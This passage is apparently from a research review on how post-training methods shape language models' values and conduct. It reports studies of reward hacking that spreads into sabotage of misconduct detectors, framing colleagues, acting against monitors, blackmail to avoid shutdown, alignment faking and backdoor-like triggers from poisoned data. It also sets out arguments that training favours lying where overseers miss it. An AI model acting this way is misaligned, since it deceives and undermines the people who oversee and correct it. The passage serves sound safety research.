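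This bound covers only the choices, but the answers in a preference dataset also carry information, and DPO trains on their text. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute used about 200,000 pairs in which, Lambert says, the preferred answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a small Qwen model. Anyone who knows this rule can fill in every label, so the labels convey almost nothing, and whatever Olmo learned from the pairs must have come from the contrast between the texts. This kind of training falls somewhere between learning from a critic, who only judges answers, and learning from a teacher, who supplies them.

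The choices also leave out the judge's reasons. A judge may prefer one answer because it covers a case the other omits, but the training signal records only the preference. Tayal and colleagues call this the "maximal compression" of verbal feedback.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) applies a similar limit to everything a designer tells a system about what it should do, and argues that safe behavior would require an impractically large number of bits of such information. But a pretrained model has already learned a lot from people's writing about what they want, so the designer doesn't have to supply that information again.

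A few bits of feedback can then change a model's behavior a lot. A hypothetical model can write as either a careful expert or a bluffer. When they don't know something, the expert admits it 90% of the time and the bluffer 10%, whatever the subject. The model starts out writing as the expert one time in ten, so it admits ignorance 18% of the time. A grader then approves three admissions, all about medicine. Each is nine times as probable from the expert as from the bluffer, so a rational learner would multiply the odds of the expert, 1 to 9, by 9 three times, which gives 81 to 1. It would now admit ignorance about 89% of the time, even on subjects where it got no feedback, such as tax law.

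Real networks don't work this neatly and need many more examples. But the arithmetic shows how 60,000 bits could matter to a model that has learned from trillions of tokens, because they would only have to select a character the model had already learned. It also shows the limit of such selection. If the candidates included a flatterer who admits ignorance 90% of the time because graders like it, the three approvals would favor the flatterer exactly as much as the expert.

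### When models pick up their opinions

Bhatia and colleagues studied which stage of training after pretraining gives a model its opinions. They adapted prompts from people in 75 countries into 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion and immigration. At intervals during training, they had each model answer every question five times, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. They measured a model's value on a topic as the average probability of each stance.

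Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances quickly. Training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, made it 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, hardly changed its neutrality but raised its support for immigration by 15 points. Nobody had designed either dataset to teach opinions, but their examples leaned the same way as these changes, with 72% of the relevant ones in WildChat neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca supportive.

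Preference training came next, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO is a relative of DPO that does not penalize a model for moving away from its starting version, and it largely stops changing the model once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin. On standard preference data, the stances moved much less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in that data usually took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style, which likely explains the smaller shift.

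To test this explanation, they had a Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one for the value and one against it. They then ran the training twice, once with the answers for the value preferred and once with the answers against it preferred. The table gives the change in the average probability of a stance, in percentage points. The rows for contrasting pairs show results for the small Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat.

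| Preference data | Topic and stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Abortion, support | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| | Immigration, support | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| | Climate action, support | +20 | +1 | +27 |
| Contrasting pairs, support preferred | Abortion, support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| | Immigration, support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| | Climate action, support | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| Contrasting pairs, opposition preferred | Abortion, oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
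| | Immigration, oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| | Climate action, oppose | +4 | +57 | +2 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes from standard feedback data, which wasn't about opinions, as minimal. That description fits DPO, but PPO raised support for climate action by 20 points and SimPO by 27, which is more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

The contrasting pairs are the stronger evidence. DPO took the small Llama model from almost never opposing abortion to opposing it nearly every time, so fine-tuning had not permanently set its stances. There were exceptions. The model's support for racism fell by 7 points when the preferred answers supported it, and it isn't clear why.

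The table is not a reliable ranking of algorithms. Bhatia and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, 20 times as high for DPO as for the other two, and this alone might explain much of DPO's lead. They attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty, and found that a weaker penalty allowed larger changes, as the formula predicts. For DPO, however, they report the reverse, which the formula does not predict. PPO also does not always preserve a model's stances, since they report shifts of up to 54 points for models that had learned from Alpaca. They print identical figures for two different models, though, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

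*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal 2026 report from Google DeepMind, tested versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had received only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) after pretraining. On tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals and cheating at a programming task, they scored much like the released versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The researchers had not expected this, and they caution that it may not hold for other companies' models.

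These results suggest that imitation does more than feedback to set a model's values in current practice. They don't show that feedback couldn't set those values, because supervised fine-tuning always came first. The first stage has the most to change, and a later stage will appear to have no effect if it rewards what the model already does.

### Five training paths and eleven mixtures

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the data more tightly. They selected multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys on which the majorities of two groups gave different answers, such as 200 questions that divided Democrats from Republicans. They did the same for two other pairs of groups, which differed in education or religion. They trained models on half of the questions, each reworded in 25 ways, and mixed the two groups' answers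 in eleven proportions, from all one group's to all the other's.

They then compared five training paths on three pretrained models. All five began with supervised fine-tuning. One stopped there, and the others added DPO, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or both in either order. In GRPO, the model gives several answers to the same question, here eight, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

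If 70% of a model's training answers are Democratic but it sides with Democrats on 90% of the questions, the researchers say it has amplified the imbalance by 20 points. The averages below cover the three models and three pairs of groups, and the highest possible average is 25. The right-hand column describes a separate experiment, in which Liu and colleagues gave a Llama model a partisan preference and then tried to train it back to an even split.

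| Training path | Average amplification | Getting back to an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 15.4 | A second round with a nearly balanced mixture is enough |
| Fine-tuning, DPO | 16.5 | A strong preference takes a clear majority of opposing answers |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO | 8.9 | About as hard as with DPO, but harder in the most extreme case |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | Harder, and sometimes no mixture works |
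| Fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | The starting preference has the strongest hold |

The formula for the best policy explains much of the right-hand column. In a balanced mixture, both groups' answers earn the same reward on average, so the old odds between them should stay the same, which is roughly what happened with DPO. Fine-tuning has nothing to preserve the old odds, so it moves the model toward whatever split the examples contain. Liu and colleagues ran GRPO without a penalty, but GRPO can learn only from answers that the model gives. If all eight answers to a question are Democratic, they earn nearly the same reward, and training can't bring back a Republican answer that the model has practically stopped giving.

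Part of the amplification comes from how the researchers scored answers. They recorded only the model's most likely answer, so a model that matched a 60/40 split exactly, giving the majority's answer a 60% probability on every question, would count as siding with the majority every time. When they compared full probabilities instead, amplification shrank, most of all for fine-tuning, but did not vanish. DPO's formula predicts amplification. At *b* = 0.1, the value Bhatia and colleagues used, it turns a 60% majority into a probability of about 98%. Amplification also largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

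The models' answers to the other half of the questions, which were not used in training, moved in the same direction, but less. In the party experiment, training on 2,500 reworded examples of 100 questions shifted the answers to 100 other questions. One would expect this if the models had already learned in pretraining which opinions tend to go together, and the later training partly selected one set of opinions.

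Selection can also happen when the data contains no opinions. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite preferences answer 5,000 questions from ordinary tests, such as grade-school mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. In every case, the smaller models came to lean toward their teacher's preferences. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often fails to remove the trait, possibly for a similar reason. A developer who reads the training data and finds nothing objectionable therefore can't be sure what a model will learn from it.

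### What opinion surveys leave out

Both studies use "values" to mean the opinions a model states on public questions. These are easy to count, but an opinion on immigration is quite different from honesty or kindness, and a model gives up nothing by stating one. Neither study gave a model a reason to act against its stated view, as Højmark and colleagues did when they made breaking a promise the only way to finish a job. A model could support honesty in every survey and still bluff whenever bluffing helped it.

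The categories can also mislead. Of 500 neutral examples from WildChat that Bhatia and colleagues examined, 62% were refusals to answer and 38% were balanced discussions. A model that learns to be "neutral" from such data may mainly learn to avoid the subject. Liu and colleagues' majority answers conceal disagreement within each group, and a model could get the same multiple-choice score from a conviction or from a habit of choosing certain options. Before Liu and colleagues trained them, the models picked the first option at least 95% of the time, so the survey couldn't measure any leanings they had from pretraining.

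Models with equal scores can also differ in how firmly they hold a view. Liu and colleagues trained models in two stages, then told them to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other side's answer. Democratic-leaning models complied on 39% of the questions if they had started out neutral, 14% if they had leaned Democratic from the start, and only 2% if they had started out Republican. The models that had started out Republican therefore looked the most committed. But when the researchers scaled down the changes from the last stage of training, those models switched back on 59% of the questions, compared with 1% for the models that had always leaned Democratic. A survey taken at the end of training would miss this difference, which matters if values are stable dispositions.

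Neither study tested the weak form of the claim directly, because every model in them that received feedback had first imitated example answers. The Allen Institute skipped that stage when it trained several versions of Olmo 3 by reinforcement learning straight from the pretrained model, with no fine-tuning and no preference pairs. It rewarded them in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, but not for anything like honesty.

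## Experiments in which the same training yields different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a pretrained model to imitate the same example answers about cheese, and the copies ended up with different values. The answers expressed tastes, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, that could reflect a liking for either affordable things or American things.

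Before the lessons on cheese preferences, Li and colleagues trained two copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on machine-written documents, each about a different model spec, a developer's statement of how its model should behave. The first copy's spec attributed the cheese preferences to a preference for affordable things, and the second's to a preference for American things. When asked after the lessons about subjects they had not covered, the first copy consistently preferred the more affordable options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

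The cheese examples still mattered, because copies trained on the documents but not on the examples showed these wider preferences less. A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose a model can write as one of three characters. The neutral character picks cream cheese over Brie half the time, while the thrifty and patriotic characters each pick it 90% of the time. The documents about affordability make the thrifty character nine times as probable as the patriotic one, but leave the neutral character much more probable than either. A rational learner then sees ten examples in which the character picks cream cheese.

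| Character | After the documents | After ten cheese examples |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 2% |
| Thrifty | 9% | 88% |
| Patriotic | 1% | 10% |

Either of the other characters is about 357 times as likely as the neutral one to make ten such choices in a row, so the examples nearly rule the neutral one out. But they can't distinguish thrift from patriotism, and the odds between those two stay at 9 to 1 however many examples follow. With the other set of documents, the last two rows would be swapped. The examples also couldn't rule out a fourth character who likes these cheeses but has no wider preference.

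Li and colleagues trained with examples rather than rewards, so they did not directly test the claim that feedback alone can give an AI its values. But a reward for choosing cream cheese would have fitted both values equally well.

### Training a model to accept its replacement

Li and colleagues also tested their method on more serious conduct. In their test, a model handles a company's email, learns from it that the company may replace the model, and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. The training examples were short conversations in which the model used no tools and could not discover such an opportunity. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

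Training on the documents and then on examples cut the rate of misconduct from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. With training on examples with written reasoning but not on the documents, the rates were 48% and 14%, respectively. The documents therefore made a large difference for Qwen2.5-32B and a smaller one for Qwen3-32B.

The difference also depends on how many examples the model gets. Li and colleagues varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000, with one training run at each size. When Qwen3 was trained on the documents first, it needed only about a tenth as many examples with written reasoning to reach the same rate of misconduct. At the largest sizes, however, the rate was close to zero even without the documents, so the test could no longer show a difference between the two methods. The documents may only have reduced the number of examples needed, or they may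 have had a further effect that a harder test would reveal.

Li and colleagues then compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first stated the rules with no explanation, the second explained the values behind them, and the third split them into many detailed rules, matching the second in length. Both longer specs reduced misconduct. Qwen2.5's reasoning sometimes misused a safety rule to justify doing harm, at a rate of 20% with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explained rules. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

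Hoffman made a similar claim about parents who give reasons, but differences between families complicated his evidence. Comparing copies of one model avoids those differences, though a model may use an explanation quite differently than a child does.

### Good conduct with and without reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared reasons with conduct more directly, using Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic had found that Claude and other companies' models sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4's pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenario, so its pretraining data could not have included accounts of the test.

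Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, training on examples of good behavior. They generated dilemmas much like the tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did nothing wrong. Training on these reduced misconduct only to 15%. Choosing the transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used for feedback training was even less effective. The team thinks the preference model's scores were a poor guide to good behavior in such situations.

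They then added instructions to the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and avoid deception, generated new transcripts, and deleted the instructions before training. The model still did nothing wrong in these transcripts, but it discussed the ethics of its choice more often. Training on the best set reduced misconduct to about 3%.

| What Claude Sonnet 4 trained on | Size in tokens | Misconduct afterward |
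|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | None | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The important comparison is between the second and third rows, whose examples show much the same conduct but led to very different results. An observer who recorded only what the model did in the training examples could not have predicted the difference. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. That is probably right, although the extra instructions may have changed the answers in other ways too.

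The last row is more surprising. Its examples look nothing like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, while in the tests Claude itself has to act. Yet 3 million tokens of advice did as well as a set about 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests. The advice also gave the best overall result on a broader audit of misconduct, whereas training on good conduct in dilemmas like the tests had improved the model's scores mostly on those tests.

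Claude had reviewed and rewritten each answer using the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's account of the character Claude should have. Without that final rewriting, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than before training, so advice alone was not enough. The benefit evidently came from the content of the answers, and a grader's score would have conveyed very little of that content.

### What survives reinforcement learning

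Like Li and colleagues, Kutasov and colleagues mostly trained on examples or documents. They report similar effects when they used the same dilemmas in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards, but give no detailed figures.

One experiment tested whether reinforcement learning erases what a model has learned from documents. It used four versions of a small Claude model. One had only ordinary fine-tuning, and the others had first trained on documents about Claude's constitution. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks meant to teach harmless behavior. This improved the ordinary version, but the versions trained on the documents kept their advantage.

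This comes close to the test that the strong form of the feedback-alone claim requires, which is to give different learners the same rewards. The rewards had a real effect, but the learners still differed afterward. However, the rewards encouraged the same kind of behavior as the documents did. Kutasov and colleagues neither claim nor believe that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

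In another experiment, the team kept the users' requests in the rewarded tasks the same but varied the instructions and added descriptions of tools that the model had no use for. Misconduct on the fictional dilemmas, where models do use tools, then fell faster during training. Most of Claude's earlier safety training had consisted of plain conversations, which the team thinks is largely why that training did not carry over to situations where Claude could act.

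### Rewards for cheating

Rewards sometimes encourage cheating. For example, a model asked to write a program can make the code exit before the tests run, so that no test fails and the model earns the full reward. Earning reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported that a model whose rewards taught it to cheat also learned other kinds of misconduct. Their summary, which thezvi quotes at length in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, describes a pretrained model that learned about some cheats from documents or its prompt and then practiced on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. It learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, it also began to reason about malicious goals, cooperate with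 malicious users and pretend to be better behaved than it was. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their own project, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting its misconduct, although nobody had rewarded it for sabotage.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed the training prompt to describe cheating as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but its other misconduct fell almost to its original level. The same cheats earned reward under either prompt, but the model learned different things from that reward depending on how the prompt described cheating. Similarly, in Lepper's nursery school experiment, a certificate reduced children's drawing when an adult had promised it, but not when it came as a surprise.

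One explanation is that cheating is evidence about character only if an honest person wouldn't do it. Suppose a model can write as an honest programmer or a dishonest one, with odds of 99 to 1 for the honest one. Under a prompt that forbids cheating, the honest programmer cheats 1% of the time and the dishonest one 50%. If training treats each rewarded cheat as evidence about which programmer is writing, each cheat should multiply the odds of the dishonest one by 50. After two cheats, the model would write as the dishonest programmer about 96% of the time. If the prompt allows cheating, both programmers might cheat 90% of the time, and the odds would stay at 99 to 1 however often the model cheated.

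Other remedies had mixed results. Closing the loopholes worked, and when cheating succeeded only half the time, the harm fell by roughly half. Deleting the examples of cheating from the training data did not help. Feedback training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied feedback training was effective, which fits the results Kutasov and colleagues later got with tools.

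Inoculation is limited because a developer can tell a model that cheating is fine in a programming exercise but can't say the same about a crucial task, as Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, pointed out in a reply quoted by thezvi. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Vie answered that crucial tasks ought to be checkable in other ways, and that a model that cheats without malice is still much better than a malicious one. Vie is right about the comparison, but many important tasks can't be checked reliably, and some cheating consists of fooling the checker.

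### Two attempts to repeat the result

Outside researchers could not repeat this experiment exactly because they didn't have Anthropic's model or its coding tasks. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) built a simpler version with Llama 3.3 70B and 103 programming problems. They made the tests incorrect, so a correct program would fail and cheating was the practical way to earn the reward.

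The replication measured misconduct with a score that averages ten results, eight from an automated audit and two from fictional dilemmas. In five runs without a permissive prompt, the model learned to cheat nearly all the time and scored between 0.25 and 0.36. When the prompt called cheating aligned behavior, the model cheated but scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. This is good support for the original finding because the model, tasks and laboratory were all different.

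The UK AI Security Institute had less success with smaller models. In March 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) reported experiments on two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models. The models learned to cheat in most runs, but wider misconduct appeared only on some tests. Among runs where the prompt described the cheats, the worst had overall misconduct scores between 4% and 6.4%. One Olmo model framed a colleague for wrongdoing 27% of the time, but gave misaligned answers to general questions only 1% to 3% of the time.

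In another version of the experiment, the models learned about the cheats from documents instead of the prompt. Golechha and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning twice on each model, with the same tasks and rewards but different random choices. Both GPT-OSS models failed to learn to cheat. The Olmo models learned, with these results:

| Model and run | Framed a colleague | Acted against a monitoring system |
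|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% |

Each model framed colleagues more often in one run and acted against the monitoring system more often in the other. Chance alone can therefore considerably affect what a model learns from a given reward scheme, much as it did for Rouly's simulated mice. Golechha and colleagues chose by hand which snapshot of each run to test, so part of the difference may come from the timing of the snapshots.

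They also found no clear benefit from permissive prompts. On Olmo 7B, the highest rates of framing and of acting against the monitor came from runs with such prompts. But they ran each prompt only once, and two runs of the same model with identical training differed by 26 percentage points on framing, so these results can't establish much either way. They also used a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and later found signs that this penalty reduces wider misconduct, which would leave less misconduct for a permissive prompt to prevent.

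Golechha and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weaker effect. Small open models may not associate cheating with bad character as strongly as Claude does, or may have a less definite self-concept. If so, learning to cheat would have little influence on the character they adopt. The models may also have memorized three simple cheats without learning anything general. Part of the difference comes from grading, because the original graders sometimes counted small models' confused or garbled answers as misconduct, while Golechha and colleagues' stricter grader did not.

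According to the first two explanations, the cause is something already present in the model before the training. Golechha and colleagues have not tested either explanation. Researchers could do so by giving a small model documents that associate cheating with bad character, then checking whether the same rewards do more harm.

### Documents that backfired

Jose and Stastny tried the opposite, testing whether a model that had already learned to regard cheating as acceptable would stay well behaved when it later learned to cheat from its rewards. If so, developers could protect a model from training mistakes they had not foreseen. They generated about 56,000 documents arguing that cheating helps developers find and fix weak tests, trained the model on them, and then gave it the usual rewards for cheating.

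The documents worked by ordinary measures, since the model spoke more favorably of cheating, kept to that view in debates and under hostile prompts, and approved more of its own cheating. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models that had not trained on the documents. Its four runs had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, all higher than any of the other five runs. There are 126 ways to pick four runs out of nine, so chance alone would make these four the highest less than 1% of the time.

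The documents had other effects that complicate the comparison. They raised misconduct on the monitoring test even before the model received any rewards, although the gap remained when Jose and Stastny left that test out. They also made the model learn to cheat sooner, so it spent more of its training being rewarded for cheating, which might account for some of the extra misconduct.

Jose and Stastny blame the model's existing association between cheating and bad character. They suspect that training on so many documents about the subject strengthened this association, even though every document argued against it. To check that documents can influence reward training at all, they wrote another set that linked cheating to particular ethical stances the model had no reason to associate with cheating. After the model was trained on these documents and then rewarded for cheating, it adopted the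 stances.

Of the experiments that use rewards, this second one is the closest to the cheese lessons. The training rewarded cheating but neither rewarded nor penalized the ethical stances, so the model must have learned the connection between them from the documents. Together, the two experiments suggest that documents can readily determine how a model generalizes when it has no prior view, but may fail or backfire when they contradict what it has already learned. However, two sets of documents tested on one model are limited evidence for a general rule.

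The failed attempt also casts doubt on asking a model about its beliefs, as other studies do in opinion surveys. Anyone who had questioned the model after it trained on the documents would have expected the documents to protect it, but its answers poorly predicted what it would learn next.

### Good conduct that depends on the prompt

A permissive prompt is present only during training, so how the model behaves without it matters a great deal. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of cheating on arithmetic puzzles, two small Qwen models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time under a prompt that encouraged it. They almost never did so once the researchers removed the encouragement, so the habit they had learned depended on that kind of prompt.

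Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show why a habit that appears only in some contexts can be dangerous. They trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. The 20% that were for fish dishes contained poison, and the rest were safe. The model seemed harmless when asked ordinary questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

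The same pattern appeared with insecure computer code. Training on such code had been known since 2025 to make models misbehave on unrelated subjects. When 20% of the training examples contained insecure code and the rest were good answers to ordinary questions, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. The rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles code. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conduct could also still misbehave when given cues related to code.

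Permissive prompts also left hidden triggers. After training, the original prompt could set off misconduct, and so could harmless prompts with a similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning. These experiments trained models to imitate examples, so they may overstate the problem for reinforcement learning. The effect was smaller but did not disappear when the models trained on their own answers or on examples with written reasoning, both of which are closer to reward training.

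Claude's good conduct also depended partly on context. In a version of the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably better when the AI in the story was named Claude than when it had another name. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they believe, and Kutasov and colleagues still found this gap in Claude Opus 4.5. Some of what the models learned seems to belong to a character called Claude, which they don't always play.

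Writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, Lindsey (December 2026) said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character, he wrote, often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment, not an experiment, but the team has investigated real cases of misconduct by Claude. It is compatible with the more encouraging results from Kutasov and colleagues, who got narrow improvements from training on dilemmas like their tests. They settled on training with advice and documents because the benefits spread further.

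## Arguments about rewards that see only outward behavior, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that a capable system trained by reward would not necessarily come to want reward. Many AI safety researchers, including Turner himself, had once assumed that it would, and that it would take control of the reward signal if it could. In his view, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. This shapes the system's habits of thought, and a desire for reward is only one of the habits that might result.

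Turner imagined a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time the robot puts trash in a can. While the robot does this, its network is presumably processing trash and cans, so the reward strengthens habits such as reaching for trash when some is in view. Thoughts about the button don't help earn the reward, so training shouldn't strengthen them. If a robot that cares about trash later works out what the button does, it should leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons and neglect trash.

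Turner rejected the argument that training must produce reward-seeking systems because it selects for high reward. By the same reasoning, people would aim to spread their genes, since evolution selected them for doing so, yet hardly anyone has that aim. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably comes with it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, then a robot that wants red objects will score as well as one that wants reward. Underdetermination is reassuring here because it leaves many possible motives besides reward-seeking.

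Not everyone accepted Turner's argument. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an AI safety forum, cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner had mainly discussed methods that adjust the policy directly, like the policy-gradient rule. His argument is harder to apply to a system that predicts reward and uses those predictions to plan.

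Turner had assumed that a learner would acquire other aims before it had a concept of reward, but a language model is trained on text about rewards and graders before it receives its first reward. He acknowledged in 2025 that he had missed this, and he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did before. He still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously, and cites as evidence an Anthropic experiment in which Claude could rewrite its own reward function but did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

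Tampering is a demanding test, however. By Turner's definition, a system optimizes reward if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. Højmark and colleagues found something close to this in the late checkpoint of o3, which usually left the task unfinished once it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. One kind of task isn't enough to establish a general motive, and Turner's forecasts also require the system to interfere with the reward signal. Still, his point about what reward does by definition has held up better than his prediction about what it will produce.

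*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, which he coauthored, gives some direct support to his claim about habits of thought. The researchers prompted a model to cheat on coding problems, kept only the answers that didn't cheat, and trained the model on those answers without the prompt. It then cheated more often. About a third of the written reasoning in the training answers stated an intention to pass the tests, and the model may have learned that intention even though a grader who looked only at the finished code would have approved every answer.

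### Which motives does training favor?

Turner's robot learns from the thoughts it happened to have when the reward arrived. The behavioral selection account, which Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* develops further, starts instead from the motives a model might have and asks how well each would do in training. A motive gains influence if the behavior it produces leads training to strengthen it. Three kinds of motive do about equally well:

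- A model may want reward itself, or something closely connected with it, such as being the version that the developer deploys.
- It may want something else in the long run, and behave well in training so as to remain in use and pursue that later.
- It may have a patchwork of narrow motives, each suited to some of its training tasks.

If all three produce the best-scoring behavior, reward can't distinguish among them, so the outcome depends on the learner's prior. A single motive that applies everywhere may have an advantage because training strengthens it on every task. The long-run schemer needs an extra step of reasoning to get from its distant goal to good behavior now, and Redwood Research suggests that the machinery for abandoning good behavior might decay if training never uses it. A patchwork is more likely if the training tasks vary little.

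The selection account is mostly compatible with Turner's argument. He describes how training changes a model, and the selection account describes which changes are likely to last. But it is more pessimistic about the motives developers want, because training can put them at a disadvantage. If a grader sometimes rewards a lie, an honest model misses that reward and a reward-seeking model gets it. Honesty can still last, because real training stops well short of the best possible score and a pretrained model may start out strongly inclined toward honesty.

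### Steven Byrnes's argument

In July 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argued that the disadvantage would eventually be fatal. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on a system's outward actions and the state of the world. He took the name from Skinner's school, though he admitted this was something of a caricature. Nearly all rewards used on language models fit the definition, since a reward model scores the text of an answer and a test runs the finished code. One exception is a curiosity bonus, which rewards a learner for encountering something it failed to predict.

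His argument can be laid out in five premises:

1. The reward depends only on outward actions and their results.
2. Overseers miss some lies, and some of those lies earn more than honesty would.
3. A capable learner can tell, at least roughly, which lies overseers would miss.
4. Training strengthens the motive that best predicts reward, and "do not get caught lying" predicts it better than "do not lie".
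5. A motive learned in small matters carries over to large ones.

Byrnes concludes that such a learner will want to break the rules, even disastrously, whenever it is confident that nobody will find out.

Friedl and colleagues prove that an honest policy and one that predicts the grader's judgments can score equally well under perfect feedback. Byrnes goes further, saying that real feedback is imperfect and that its imperfections favor the policy that predicts the grader.

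In a hypothetical reward scheme, for example, an honest answer earns 0 points, a lie the grader misses earns 1, and a lie it catches loses 3. The grader catches lies on 90% of questions.

| Policy | Average reward per question |
|---|---|
| Never lie | 0 |
| Always lie | 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 |
| Lie only where the grader would miss it | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |

The grader catches enough lies that lying indiscriminately scores very badly, but the selective liar still scores higher than the honest model. With a grader that catches 99% of lies, the advantage shrinks to 0.01, and it disappears only when the grader catches every lie. The selective liar also has to predict well which lies the grader will miss. If a proportion *q* of the lies it thinks are safe go uncaught, the lies it thinks are safe earn *q* − 3(1 − *q*) each on average, which is positive only if *q* is above 0.75.

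Byrnes's argument mainly concerns a future kind of AI that learns as he thinks the brain does, with foresight and long-term plans. He would extend it to language models only if their abilities came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning, which he doesn't think is true today. He also limits the argument to what a system would want, leaving open whether it would ever get the chance to act.

### Rewards that respond to thoughts

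People also grow up among overseers who miss things, yet many people are honest when alone. Byrnes explains this by arguing that the brain's reward system isn't behaviorist. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he describes a drive he calls Approval Reward. The brain produces a reward when someone seems pleased with us and, he argues, also when that person is absent and we only imagine their approval. A person can therefore take pride in following a rule even when nobody is checking. A related drive, which he calls Sympathy Reward in *Social drives 1*, makes people want to see their friends happy.

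According to Byrnes, a robot whose trainer secretly rewarded it for following rules would acquire a "desire to be noticed following the rules" and would be ruthless underneath.

Skinner also thought that approval reinforces nearly everyone, but he explained behavior without mentioning mental events. Byrnes's drive depends on mental events, because the reward has to respond to a thought about Zoe. This drive explains unobserved honesty better than a prediction that other people will reinforce it does. The biology is much less certain, because Byrnes attributes these drives to small groups of cells in the hypothalamus whose role is still a hypothesis. He says that nobody has worked out the details well enough to build the drive into a machine. He also says it produces status-seeking and blame-avoidance, so a faithful copy would give a machine some unattractive motives too.

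Language models complicate the contrast, since they learn from human writing and often act as if they had something like Approval Reward. Optimists take this as a reason for hope, while pessimists expect the resemblance to break down as models become more capable. Byrnes doesn't take a side, partly because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level general intelligence.

### Objections and replies

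Byrnes argues that reward training handles exceptions easily, so a learner won't necessarily settle on "do not lie" just because it is the simpler rule, as one might naturally object. A program that plays Pac-Man, for example, learns to avoid the ghosts except when they turn blue. Simplicity might break a tie, he says, but the learner will have seen evidence that the exception brings more reward.

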